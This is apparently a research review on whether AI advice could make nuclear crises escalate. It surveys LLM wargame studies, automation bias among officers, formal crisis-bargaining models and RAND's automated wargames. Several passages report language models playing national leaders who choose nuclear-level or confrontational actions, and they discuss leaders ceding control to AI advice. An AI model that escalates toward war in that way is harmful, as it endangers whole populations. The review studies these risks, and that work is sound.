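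League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals may cause escalation more than the model's character does. They ran each version only a few times and don't know whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. Theirs seems to be the only published follow-up to Payne, and they don't name their models, so it is unclear whether any particular newer model would behave as Payne's did.

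The models' training may matter too. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats but contains much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and mostly keep their doubts private. A model trained on public texts could therefore learn a one-sided view of how leaders behave. But if League and Dawson's players used the same models throughout, training alone would not explain why they escalated in only one version of the game.

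Running the same game thousands of times would give a more precise estimate of how one model behaves under one set of rules, but it would not settle these questions, because any bias in the model or the rules would remain. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history like this could give the same bad advice every time, and its consistency could make the advice look reliable.

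### Are models more aggressive than people?

Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the Taiwan game, with each model simulating a discussion among six experts. The models' choices did not differ significantly from the human teams' on 16 of the 21 possible actions for GPT-3.5, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. By this count, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, appears most like the experts, but a comparison with only 48 human teams can easily miss real differences.

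This study's results are more mixed than Payne's summary that models were significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use the AI weapon, though only to help with targeting. After the accident, the models differed from the experts but showed no clear pattern towards escalation. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three. It fired on Chinese vessels more often when the instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis.

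The simulated discussions were also poor imitations of a human staff meeting. The simulated experts hardly disagreed, and making them all pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the outcome. They would be a poor substitute for officers in a study of automation bias, because real officers differ in how much they trust a machine and can argue about its advice.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a wargame about a Taiwan crisis, held at George Mason University, in which a human team acted more aggressively than an AI team, which mostly reacted and defended. One game is little evidence about people or AI in general, but it gives some reason not to assume that AI advice would always push a government towards war.

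### When would an aggressive model make war more likely?

An aggressive model in an advisory role raises the risk of war only if people follow its advice when they would otherwise have held back. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders might come to rely on a model so much that it is effectively in charge. But no people took part in their simulations or Payne's, so neither shows how likely this is.

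Suppose that a military staff working alone would recommend strikes in 30 crises out of 100. A model disagrees with them in 30 of the 100. In 20 cases it recommends a strike when they would hold back, and in ten it recommends holding back when they would strike. The model is clearly more aggressive than the staff, but its effect depends on which advice they follow:

| How the staff respond when the model disagrees | Strikes recommended in 100 crises |
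|---|---|
| Ignore it every time | 30 |
| Follow it a tenth of the time | 31 |
| Follow it every time | 40 |
| Follow a tenth of its advice to strike and half its advice to hold back | 27 |

In the last row, an aggressive model makes strikes less common. This is plausible, since the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were more reluctant to approve strikes when the intelligence came from AI. The opposite could happen with warnings of attack, which are riskier to reject.

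The model's role also matters. Payne's models played national leaders who had to choose an action every turn, while a planning tool might offer a commander several options. If all the options were aggressive, the tool could push even a commander who chose carefully among them towards escalation.

A game would measure officers' responses more directly, but the officers would know that nobody could die. Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes may make players more willing to take risks. Players may also check advice less carefully, or reject it more freely because nobody will blame them for ignoring a correct warning. Comparing groups within the same game helps if the artificial setting affects all of them equally, but players may still follow advice more or less often than they would in a real crisis.

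The simulations by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne also leave out the lower levels of command where many of these errors would occur. One model decides for each country, so no watch officer can accept a false alarm and pass it up to the leader. The closest equivalent is Payne's accident rule, which represents miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. But they happened at random, while errors from automation bias would be more likely when software was wrong and its users had good reason to trust it.

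## Do formal models of crisis bargaining include automation or lower-level command?

A formal model of a crisis is a set of mathematical assumptions about what each state wants, knows and can do. Scholars use it to work out what sensible leaders would choose and when those choices would end in war. Most of these models have only two players, one for each state. These two-player models can represent a watch officer's belief in a false alarm only indirectly, as a change in what the state knows or how likely it is to have an accident.

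### Why there is usually a deal that beats war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states fight, given that war is costly for both sides. In its model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as a territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. War costs A c_A and costs B c_B, measured in the same units as the territory's value. A therefore expects p − c_A from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − c_B.

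A prefers peace if its share is above p − c_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + c_B. The shares between these limits form the bargaining range, which exists whenever war costs anything.

For example, suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, and war would cost A 10% of the territory's value and B 15%. Fighting is worth 50% of the territory to A and 25% to B, so any deal that gives A between 50% and 75% is better for both than war. If they settled on 60% for A, A would be 10 points better off than after a war, and B 15 points.

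The result requires that the states can divide what they are arguing about, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere, and that their leaders don't seek out risk. Under those conditions, explaining a war requires identifying what stopped the two sides from finding a better deal or from trusting each other to keep it. Their both expecting to gain from the war isn't a sufficient explanation.

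### When states know too little about each other

Suppose A doesn't know how much B would suffer in a war. A thinks there is a 70% chance that war would cost B 25% of the territory's value, and a 30% chance that it would cost B only 5%. If A demands 65% of the territory, B will accept in either case. If A demands 85%, B will accept if its costs are high and fight if they are low. The larger demand gives A 74.5% on average (0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 50, where 50 is A's payoff from war), which is more than 65%, so A makes it and runs a 30% risk of a war that both sides could have avoided.

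B can't solve the problem by telling A that it is willing to fight, because B would say so even if it were unwilling. Fearon proves that when B loses nothing by making an announcement, A will normally make the same demand whatever B announces. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador against Austrian military measures in Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

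A state can make its warning more believable by doing something expensive or risky, such as mobilising troops. But the actions that most clearly show a willingness to fight often make war more likely.

States may also disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 70% chance, A will want at least 70% of the territory and B at least 55%, so no division satisfies both. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had much better intelligence, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about it, and Japan might have ruined its attack by revealing its war plan.

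This part of the model covers some machine advice. If A's software gives A knowledge of B's forces that B doesn't know A has, A has private information in the usual sense. But Fearon defines rationality strictly, so two leaders with the same information must reach the same estimate. His model therefore doesn't cover cases where both sides have the same satellite images but their analysts or software draw different conclusions. Fearon would call this bounded rationality, meaning people's limited ability to work through a complex problem.

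Fearon suspected that this omission might be important. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders whose rival refused to back down should become less confident of winning a war. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way during a crisis, and suggested that bounded rationality might be the more important cause of disagreements about strength.

### When states can't trust each other to keep a deal

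Even states that agree about everything may fight if neither can rely on the other's promises. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it attacked first, but only 45% if B did. With the same costs as in the first example, A will refrain from attacking only if it has more than 65% of the territory, and B will refrain only if A has less than 60%, so no division satisfies both. In general, no division can satisfy both sides when the advantage of attacking first is greater than their combined costs of war.

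Fearon doubts that such an extreme advantage explains many wars. More often, an advantage from striking first would shrink the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. If A won 70% of the time by attacking first and 50% of the time when attacked, the range would be five points wide instead of 25. A false warning of attack would be especially dangerous in that situation, but states in this model know the odds and decide whether to strike without receiving any warnings.

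A state may also fight now because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year, each year's benefits count for 90% as much as those of the year before, and war would reduce B's payoff by 2. A's chance of winning is 30% this year but will be 60% from next year on. Fighting now is worth 5 to B. Peace is worth at most 2.8 to B, because even if A offers it the whole territory this year, A will demand 80% once it is stronger. A would promise to demand less in future, but B can't hold it to that promise.

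In all these cases, each state is a unitary actor. Fearon says so, and notes that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for the subject. The best-known way to relax the assumption is to add the public. Leaders who would lose support at home by backing down can make more believable threats. This divides the state into a leader and an audience, but still leaves out the officers who tell the leader what is happening.

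### Brinkmanship and the risk nobody chooses

The states in Fearon's model go to war on purpose. When two states could destroy each other with nuclear weapons, neither has a sensible reason to start a nuclear war, so threats to start one are hard to believe. In the 1960s the American economist Thomas Schelling proposed that such states could instead practise brinkmanship, pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

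*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) retells Schelling's comparison of nuclear brinkmanship to two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge, where the ground might give way. The climber with less resolve, meaning less willingness to accept losses or risks to get their way, will give in sooner.

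For example, suppose winning a dispute is worth 10 to A and 4 to B, while for each of them nuclear war is worth −100 and backing down is worth 0. If A expects B to give in next, it can sensibly accept up to a 9% risk of war (10/110). B's limit is about 4% (4/104). A can therefore win by creating a 5% risk, provided both know these limits. In real crises, states don't know each other's limits. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) models brinkmanship as a series of moves by states that are each unsure of the other's resolve. Each may then keep going in the hope that the other is about to stop.

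In these models, disaster happens by chance, with a probability that the scholar chooses. That probability covers everything that might go wrong, such as a radar fault, a misread map or an officer who exceeds orders. Subordinates and machines therefore appear only as part of a single number, which the leaders are assumed to know.

Pauly and McDermott think Powell's model leaves out too much because it includes only "autonomous" risk, which arises from being in a crisis and grows as the crisis continues. Leaders may also create risks deliberately, and unless they have built a doomsday machine, they must still decide how to respond to an accident. They might overreact out of anger or fear, or misread the other side's intentions.

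The Soviet false alarm of 1983 supports Pauly and McDermott's view that an accident leaves people with a choice. But Petrov, who made that choice, was a lieutenant colonel, and they deliberately focus on the leader with authority over nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that bureaucracy is another likely source of risk but leave it to others.

### Automation as an accident rate

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) comes closest to including automation in a formal model of brinkmanship. In its model, a defender decides how strongly to arm, and a challenger decides whether to try to seize an asset. If the challenger tries, the defender can give way or fight a conventional war, which might become nuclear by accident.

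Such accidents occur at rate n. Schram writes that n is higher when a state's nuclear launch decisions are more decentralised or automated, when it has more weapons, or when fighting takes place near important nuclear sites. A conventional war ends at rate α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the general pace of conventional wars. The war therefore ends in a nuclear exchange with probability n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))).

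Suppose α is 0.25 and n is 0.02 per month. An evenly matched war lasts about a month on average and has a 2% chance of becoming nuclear. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the war lasts about 11 days on average and the risk is 0.7%. Schram uses this reasoning to explain why the Soviet Union might crush the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully despite the nuclear danger, since a quick victory left less time for accidents.

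To deter an attack, the defender must be strong enough to be willing to fight, and strong enough to make fighting a bad choice for the challenger. A higher accident rate makes the defender less willing to fight, but it also makes war worse for the challenger. Doubling n can therefore mean that the defender needs either more forces or fewer. Applying Schram's formulas to some invented numbers gives this result:

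| Value of the asset to each side | Chance of winning needed to deter, n = 0.01 | Chance of winning needed to deter, n = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (0.8) | 60% | 67% |
| Higher (1.5) | 75% | 62.5% |

*Each side pays 0.4 a month for conventional fighting and loses 10 in a nuclear exchange; α is 0.25.*

So automation affects this model's predictions only because a change in launch arrangements changes n. In explaining n, Schram mentions faulty warning signals, human error and soldiers who do things a unitary decision maker would not want, but these all have the same effect in the equations. If an army trained its officers to catch more of a machine's errors, n would presumably fall, but the equations don't show by how much, or whether better software would reduce it more.

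Schram's complete-information model also assumes that both sides know n, which excludes disagreements about it. Suppose a defender of the higher-value asset thinks n is 0.02 and arms until it has a 62.5% chance of winning, which it expects to be enough to deter an attack. The challenger trusts both sides' automated systems more and thinks n is 0.01. It would be deterred only if the defender had a 75% chance of winning, so it attacks and the defender fights. In this example, the states go to war because they trust automated systems to different degrees, even though they agree about everything else.

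Another limitation is that accidents can happen only after fighting starts. If the challenger does nothing, the game ends peacefully. Schram notes that the model doesn't cover the Cuban Missile Crisis for this reason. It also doesn't cover the false alarm of 1983, because the Soviet Union and the United States were not fighting each other when Petrov received the satellite warning of an attack.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) presents an earlier model that also connects military strength to the risk of escalation. According to Schram, adding forces in that model always increases the risk, and the defender can adjust the nuclear danger directly without changing its chance of winning the conventional war. The model therefore gives a leader a lot of control over the danger, even though it arises from other people's mistakes.

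### Options between peace and war

Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, study crises in which states can also impose sanctions, arm rebels, launch cyberattacks or carry out limited air strikes. In standard models, a state that privately knows it would do well in a war is more likely to end up fighting one. Kenkel and Schram show that this may not be true when the state has such an alternative.

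In one example, a weaker defender would gain 0.1 from war and 0.05 from a limited response, while a stronger one would gain 0.2 from war and 0.3 from a limited response. Accepting the challenger's action would be worth nothing to either. The weaker defender therefore goes to war, while the stronger one chooses the limited response. Without the limited option, both would fight.

The real-world example is Israel's 2007 air strike on a Syrian nuclear reactor, in which Israel used electronic warfare to impair Syria's air defences. In the model, electronic warfare is a private capability that makes a limited strike more attractive to Israel. The model omits the Syrian operators who would have relied on those air defences for warning, although such an attack works better if operators take an empty screen as proof that no aircraft are coming.

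The 2023 model has no accidental escalation. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, add it. A defender can respond cautiously, which keeps 40% of the prize with a 5% risk of war, or boldly, which keeps 75% with a 20% risk. In what they call a contest of nerves, defenders differ only in how bad war would be for them. In a contest of capabilities, they also differ in how much the responses cost them. Their examples give these average payoffs:

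| | Cautious response | Bold response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest of nerves, less resolved defender | 0.28 | 0.20 | Cautious |
| Contest of nerves, more resolved defender | 0.33 | 0.40 | Bold |
| Contest of capabilities, less resolved defender | −0.085 | 0.04 | Bold |
| Contest of capabilities, more resolved defender | 0.275 | 0.18 | Cautious |

In the contest of nerves, the more resolved state takes the greater risk, as Schelling's example of the climbers suggests. In the contest of capabilities, it takes the smaller risk because it can respond cautiously with very little loss. Kenkel and Schram prove that the first pattern holds in every contest of nerves, whatever the rules for offers and counteroffers, and that the second can occur under many such rules.

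These results are broad, but they all treat the risk of accidental war as a fixed feature of the situation. Kenkel and Schram mention a faulty missile detection system and a Russian general who strikes a NATO country by mistake or out of malice. Their model represents both with a function R(h), which gives the risk for each level of action h. The defender knows this function exactly and chooses h accordingly.

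### Faulty detectors and biased advisers

Some scholars model errors in what a government learns about an attack. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky consider a defender facing several possible attackers, with cyberattacks as the main example. The defender receives a signal that may miss an attack, report one that never happened or identify the wrong attacker. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

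They show that fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but that detecting more attacks can weaken it if the additional attacks are hard to trace. Suppose a defender retaliates only if it is at least 70% sure that a particular rival was responsible, and an alert used to mean an 80% chance that it was. If a more sensitive detector also picks up attacks that could have come from anyone, an alert might mean only a 50% chance. The defender then stops retaliating, and the rival has less to fear.

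This is the closest thing in crisis modelling to a warning system with a known error rate. The model includes the machine's errors but not automation bias, because the defender always draws the correct conclusion from the signal. Unlike the operator in the earlier warning example, it never mistakes a 9% chance of attack for near certainty. It also receives the signal directly, with no officer in between who might accept a false alarm or dismiss a real one.

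Models of advice do include an intermediary. In the standard one, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an adviser knows something that the decision maker doesn't, but the two want somewhat different things. Economists and political scientists have applied this model to many kinds of experts and officials.

Suppose an intelligence chief knows how serious a threat is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The leader wants a response that matches the threat, while the chief always wants one 10 points stronger. The leader can't trust an exact figure because the chief would exaggerate it. The chief can credibly report only whether the threat is below or above 30, and the leader responds at 15 if it is below and 65 if it is above. If the threat is exactly 30, the chief wants a response of 40 and is equally unhappy with both, so the chief has no reason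 to lie about whether the threat is above or below 30.

Models of delegated diplomacy start from the same kind of disagreement, with an envoy in place of the intelligence chief. An envoy known to sympathise with the other side has less reason to bluff, and so may be more believable when warning that the government will fight.

These models do include lower-level command, but the subordinate in them distorts information on purpose. An officer who believes a wrong label from software may share the leader's goals and report honestly. A leader can deal with a hawkish adviser by discounting the advice or appointing someone else, but neither helps much against an honest mistake, particularly if the replacement uses the same software.

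### Recent work on AI

Most recent writing on AI and crises does not use formal models, and little of it concerns people who receive advice. According to CSIS, most of the literature on AI and war focuses more on risk and ethics than on bargaining advantages. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) reports the findings of a Harvard study group on uses of AI in military bargaining and crisis diplomacy.

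*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that a leader who activates an automated nuclear system can make more credible nuclear threats than one who keeps full human control, because the decision no longer depends on someone choosing to carry out a suicidal threat. States might therefore have a reason to automate. A modeller could use this argument, which offers a different solution to Schelling's problem of making such threats credible. However, it concerns a machine that acts for the leader, whereas automation bias requires a person who could have refused a machine's advice.

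Other work concerns bargaining between AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes qualitatively how AIs might make commitments to each other. In 2026 a researcher sought $70,000 on the funding site Manifund for *Threat models for AI-enabled crisis instability*, a project on how delegating strategic decisions to AI agents could cause escalation or prevent agreement between states. The researcher states that detailed models of this kind don't yet exist, a claim that supports the request for funding, and also identifies escalation and bargaining failure as separate problems that need their own models.

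No published formal model seems to include a person who stands between a machine and a national leader and who may wrongly accept or reject the machine's output. Such a model may already exist as a draft, since political scientists often circulate papers for years before publishing them.

### When would more detail change the predictions?

Leaving watch officers out of these models may be reasonable, since every model has to simplify. A modeller who added each level of command, with its own software and habits, would have to choose values for dozens of parameters with little evidence for most of them, and could then get almost any result from the model.

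Fearon defends the unitary actor as a starting point. He argues that scholars can't tell how much irrationality or domestic politics contributes to war until they know what rational, unified states would do. A simple model also makes it easier to see which assumption produces a result. His own model led him to suggest that bounded rationality deserved more attention.

The accident rate in brinkmanship models can be defended in a similar way. If a leader knows that a bold response carries a 20% risk of war, the leader should make the same choice whether that risk comes from bad sensors, officers who trust software too much or undisciplined pilots. Even if officers rely on software more under the time pressure of a crisis, Kenkel and Schram's R(h) can account for this by rising more steeply as the action becomes bolder.

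The detail becomes useful if leaders are wrong about the risk. In the contest of nerves, the more resolved defender chooses the bold response because it believes the risk is 20%. If the true risk is above 24%, the cautious response is better. At 30%, the defender's expected payoff is 0.225 from the bold response and 0.33 from the cautious one. An error of this size seems quite possible, since the armed forces publish few figures on how often their software is wrong and almost none on how often their officers notice. Knowing where the risk comes from would help predict which leaders will misjudge it, and in which direction.

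Kenkel and Schram accept that simplifying assumptions are useful, but they replaced the choice between peace and all-out war because it had produced a misleading rule about which states fight. By the same standard, lower-level command would be worth adding to a model if leaving it out led to misleading conclusions. That would happen if, for example, two states with the same average accident rate behaved differently because one had officers who accepted false alarms and the other had officers who dismissed real ones.

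They probably would behave differently, because a mistaken report usually doesn't cause a war by itself. It changes what a leader believes before the leader makes a deliberate choice, and it can also change what the other side believes. In Fearon's model, moving forces can show resolve because the state's leader chose to pay for it. If a theatre commander moves aircraft after a false warning, as in the earlier example, the rival may draw the same conclusion from a decision the leader never made. An accident rate can't represent this, because no accident has started a war. Both sides are still bargaining, but one has a false idea of what the other intends.

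## Which theories of escalation look below the national leader?

Scholars who use case histories rather than equations have written about officers, staffs and routines for more than fifty years. Several of their theories explain how a subordinate can push a crisis towards war without an order from the leader. Fewer cover machines that give wrong information, and even fewer cover people who trust a machine too much or too little.

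### Routines and war plans

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, in three ways. The first treats each government as a single rational actor, the second as a collection of organisations with their own routines, and the third as a contest between officials with different jobs and interests. Under the second explanation, a leader can only choose from what the organisations already know how to do, and they will do it in their usual way.

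Allison's best-known example is the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Moscow shipped the missiles there in great secrecy, but the crews who built the launch sites used the same layout as in the Soviet Union and at first did little to hide them. American analysts recognised the layout in photographs from a U-2 spy plane. This uneven secrecy is puzzling if one person planned the whole operation. It makes more sense if one organisation handled the shipping and another built the sites as it always had in the Soviet Union, where it had never needed camouflage.

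Allison's theory fits the Patriot crews of 2003 quite well, because they followed Army guidance that made automatic fire the default. It fits less well when two officers have the same orders but one trusts the software more than the other. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose their senior officials and decide which routines to overrule, so blaming the bureaucracy excuses the president. His objection is good for a major decision such as the blockade of Cuba, but few leaders would think to ask about the layout of a missile site.

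Barry Posen studied what happens when routine military operations threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, lists Posen's three main causes of inadvertent escalation:

- The security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe.
- The fog of war, meaning the confusion and uncertainty of gathering and passing on information during a conflict.
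- Offensive military strategy and doctrine.

An air force that wants to bomb an airfield, for example, will usually attack the radars around it first. If the enemy also uses those radars to watch for nuclear bombers, it loses part of its warning system and may think a nuclear attack is coming.

Posen's main case at sea was the US Navy's plan in the 1980s to send attack submarines into the waters north of Norway early in a war with the Soviet Union, which kept many of its nuclear missile submarines there. American crews hunting other Soviet submarines could have sunk some of these, and Soviet leaders would have seen their ability to retaliate steadily shrink. That war never happened, so Posen could study only the plans and the likely reactions. The case is also not purely one of inadvertent escalation, because the head of the US Navy wrote publicly in 1986 that sinking missile submarines was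 part of the strategy.

Subordinates matter a great deal in this theory because military planners choose the targets and their order, and a leader who approves a conventional campaign may not realise that it threatens nuclear forces. A faulty sensor could add to the fog of war, but the theory doesn't distinguish a staff that accepts its readings from one that checks them.

### Accidents, warnings and launch orders

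In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and faults spread before anyone can stop them. His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was closed, and more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. This resembles an omission error, although Perrow blamed the design of the system more than the operators' trust in the panel.

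Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested Perrow's theory against the history of American nuclear weapons. The rival view, high reliability theory, holds that good organisations can prevent such accidents with backups, training and a strong safety culture. Sagan found many more close calls than that view would suggest.

One false alarm occurred on 28 October 1962, the last day of the most dangerous phase of the Cuban crisis. A radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, near Tampa. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have checked the report were not operating. The unit that normally told the station about passing satellites had been busy with other work because of the crisis. The air-defence headquarters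 learned that the alarm was false after the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion.

The crisis had therefore made a false alarm more likely and more believable. A model in which each safeguard has its own fixed chance of failure would leave this out, because the same crisis weakened several safeguards at once. Defenders of high reliability theory can reply that none of Sagan's close calls led to a nuclear explosion, but it is hard to tell how many of those successes were due to good safeguards and how many to luck.

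Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, examined how little time such safeguards would have. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he argued that both superpowers had come to depend on launching their missiles after a warning but before the enemy's landed. Each feared that a first strike would kill its leaders or cut their links to the forces. Officers in the warning centres would have had only a few minutes to judge whether an attack was real, and the leader only a few more to choose from prepared plans.

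On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers at the US warning centre in Colorado, and its screens showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers compared the screens with the original data from satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles, and rejected the warning within about six minutes. If missiles from a nearby submarine had been ten minutes away, a six-minute check would have left about four minutes for the rest of the response.

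Blair's theory comes closest to explaining why people might rely on a machine more at some times than at others. Officers with less time can check less. But in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, officers under severe time pressure still rejected the warnings, which suggests that a deadline alone doesn't determine whether they rely on the machine. Their habits and trust in the equipment presumably mattered too.

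Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), studied the conflict between leaders' desire for nuclear weapons that always work when they order their use and their desire for weapons that never work otherwise. Locks and codes reduce the chance of unauthorised use but could stop a crew from carrying out a real order. Giving commanders authority in advance has the opposite effect.

Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 were alarmed to find American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. The Navy's missile submarines had no such locks throughout the Cold War, partly because an unlocking code might not reach a submarine at sea. Davis (1989) points out in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that submarine crews could physically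 launch without codes from the national leadership, though under strict controls.

Davis defines a situation as stable only if neither the leaders nor anyone else in control of nuclear weapons feels driven to strike first. Commanders given authority in wartime might think mainly about completing their mission, and might have worse information and advice than the leader. Davis leaves out computer-controlled weapons.

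A crew that refuses a genuine launch order is like an officer who rejects correct advice, and a crew that obeys a false order is like an officer who accepts wrong advice. The comparison suggests that the conflict Feaver describes need not be absolute, because officers can reduce both errors at once, and a faster way to confirm orders could help crews do the same. Feaver's theory includes faults in weapons and locks, but it is about how much authority leaders give to subordinates and contains little about how much subordinates trust a machine.

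### Misperception and groups

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that decision makers fit new evidence to what they already think, and that they tend to see a rival government as more united and deliberate than it is. On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 sent to collect air samples got lost and flew over Siberia. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy the next day, asking whether the flight was a provocation and warning that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

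In Jervis's theory, subordinates matter mostly because foreign leaders misread what they do. A pilot's navigation error had raised a question about American policy, and a theatre commander's reaction to a false warning could do the same.

Jervis also described two competing models of escalation. In the deterrence model, escalation happens because threats fail to convince an opponent, and in the spiral model it happens because threats provoke one. In *What is Escalation*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) tested both models against actions in 475 crises by measuring whether each kind of action tended to shorten or lengthen a crisis. They found support for neither model in its classic form. They describe their data as actions that leaders have chosen, but their main categories, such as border violations, clashes and raised alerts, don't separate what a leader ordered from what a local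 commander did alone, so a stray U-2 would presumably count as an American border violation.

A group of advisers might correct an individual's mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this for three biases that can make people more willing to fight. People may dislike a proposal because an adversary made it, assume that an adversary's harmful acts were intentional, or take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Three large experiments compared individuals with groups, some hierarchical and others made up of equals.

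The groups were just as biased as the individuals. Neither structure significantly reduced the biases, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people, though they were slightly more likely to disagree. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea that groups cure bad decisions (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022).

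None of this research tested advice from machines, but it is a reason not to assume that a staff will catch its members' errors. Suppose each of three officers would accept a wrong label from software 20% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the group would accept the label about 10% of the time when the majority decided, and only 0.8% of the time when all three had to agree. But if all three trust the software for the same reason, they will tend to be wrong together, and the figure stays near 20% under either rule. Kertzer and colleagues' results resemble the last case, because group members tended to share the same bias.

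The groups in these experiments also discussed a problem together, whereas a headquarters in a military chain of command may receive only a conclusion and never see the evidence. Research on real governments, too, has mostly looked at people near the top. In a talk at the University of Michigan (2022), Kertzer presented a dataset of 2,881 discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and argued that the advisers' own attitudes to force affected what the country did. A watch officer almost never has that access to the president.

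### RAND's automated wargames

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND wrote several levels of command into computer programs. *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) traces the project to a 1978 complaint from the Defense Science Board, which later reviewed Patriot. Wargames with human teams were realistic but could not be repeated exactly, and computer simulations, which could, left out political judgment. RAND's new Strategy Assessment Center tried to combine the two by replacing the human teams with programs representing the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries. Another program simulated the fighting.

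The programs made decisions with explicit rules. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes one rule in the Soviet program. If Soviet forces are fighting in Southwest Asia without American involvement and the American Rapid Deployment Force is on its way, the program treats this as warning of a war with the United States there. RAND wrote alternative Soviet leaders, called Ivans, and American ones, called Sams, with different attitudes to risk and nuclear weapons. Before acting, a simulated leader could test a plan by running the game forward against its own model of the opponent, which might be wrong.

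In *Treatment of Escalation in the RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, Glaser and Davis (1983) considered formal decision analysis as an alternative and concluded that it could be invaluable for writing and testing rules, even if little of it appeared in the finished programs.

Below the national leadership, the design had four levels:

- The global level did the work of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department, coordinating plans and dealing with other countries.
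- The supertheatre level covered regions with several theatres, such as NATO's command in Europe.
- The area level represented theatre commanders, for example in Central Europe.
- The operational level managed daily ground and air combat.

Shukiar wrote that in 1985 the global and supertheatre plans had little or no military content and mostly passed control to other levels. The theatre plans did much more. Each followed a script for preparing, fighting and ending a campaign, and checked for events that the script didn't allow. If the enemy used nuclear weapons during a conventional campaign, for example, the theatre plan reported this to the level above, with a reason and a recommendation from a fixed list. That level could then loosen the limits on the plan, change its settings or replace it.

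RAND set up the reporting this way because theatre commanders are usually the ones who notice such problems in real life. A subordinate's report could therefore lead to a new national decision. Davis and colleagues also made the military levels behave more like Allison's organisations, with narrow goals and set routines, while the national level reconsidered the whole situation each time.

The national leadership remained a single actor. In *Automated War Gaming as a Technique for Exploring Strategic Command and Control* (1983), Davis, Stan and Bennett planned to begin modeling governments that don't decide as one. By 1986 the team had postponed this because it cared mainly about how a country behaved towards others. The model could still represent a divided government as a leader who acted late or took only partial measures.

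The design also allowed leaders to be wrong about the facts. One side's programs could not read the other side's data, so each side would act on its own picture of the enemy. Shukiar suggested that the simplest version could show the true situation from 24 hours earlier, but in 1985 nobody had written the rules for this. Davis and colleagues listed intelligence failures, communication failures, bias and misjudgment as possible reasons for a leader's mistakes. None of the levels represented a watch officer reading a warning screen, so a faulty screen and a careless officer would have had the same effect on the leader's beliefs.

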